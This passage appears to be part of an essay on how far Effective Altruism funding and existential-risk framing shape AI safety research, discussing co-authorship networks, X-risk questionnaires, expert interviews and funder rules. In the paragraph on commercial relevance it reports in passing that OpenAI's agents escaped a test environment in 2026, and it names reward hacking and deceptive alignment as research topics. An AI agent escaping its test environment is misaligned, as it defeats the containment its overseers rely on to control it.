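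None of this measures dependence on EA, because Roytburg and Miller did not record who paid for the papers. Their remark that EA heavily influences the safety field is background, not a finding. Safety and ethics researchers may also work apart because they need different skills. Someone who tests whether a model can resist attack may have little reason to write papers with someone who interviews people denied benefits by an algorithm. Safety researchers could be just as isolated from ethicists if companies and the Chinese government funded every safety paper, and an EA donor could reduce the separation by paying for joint projects.

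A study of dependence would add each author's funders and training to the same network. Researchers could then remove the authors who had relied on EA-linked money and count the remaining papers and connections between safety researchers.

### Whether existential risk still shapes research without EA

Researchers can use a concept developed by rationalists or EA grantees without being influenced by those people now. Influence on how researchers choose problems is harder to assess, because they could keep choosing problems based on their relevance to human extinction long after forgetting who taught them to.

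*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie, shows how this can happen without a documented tie to EA. Navaie gives only a Lancaster University affiliation but defines the field's mission as ensuring that catastrophic failures never occur. A success rate of 99.9 percent would be excellent in most AI research, but Navaie argues that the other 0.1 percent could hide an existential catastrophe. A researcher who accepts this will spend more time looking for rare failures and less time improving average scores.

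In other cases, researchers may cite existential risk to justify work they would have done anyway. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) includes an "X-Risk Sheet," a questionnaire on how a paper might reduce existential risk, based on a framework by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika. According to the answers, automated forecasting could help political leaders make better decisions and lower the risk of conflict. But governments and businesses want better forecasts for many other reasons, so the questionnaire does not establish why the researchers chose the subject.

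Interviews with safety experts have a similar weakness. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked which research would reduce existential risk the most. Many worried about an AI takeover, though the experts disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. The question set existential risk as the standard, so the answers cannot show whether the experts would have chosen it themselves.

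Problems with no immediate commercial use are a better test. Reward hacking annoys customers, so a company would study it even if nobody feared extinction. Research on deceptive alignment had no obvious market in 2019, and people who worked on it then were more likely to be worried about much more capable systems. If researchers without EA training or funding take up such a problem, that worry has probably spread beyond the movement. This test gets harder to use as AI improves. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026, any company had a practical reason to study whether its agents would stay under control. DARPA also funds work on control and interpretability for national security, so research topics alone are no longer strong evidence of what researchers believe.

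Concern about existential risk can shape a research agenda without coming from EA. Wiener and Yudkowsky wrote about dangerous machines before the movement existed, and Yoshua Bengio says he reached the same concern by watching AI progress. EA's current influence is easier to see in the rules funders set, such as Project Tailwind's restriction to catastrophic risks from AI.

Looking at what researchers do after such a grant ends would help separate the two kinds of influence. If a professor takes EA-linked money to study deceptive models and then continues the work on a government grant, her research agenda no longer depends on the original donor. If she returns to image recognition even though other funding for the work is available, the donor's money probably kept her working on the problem.
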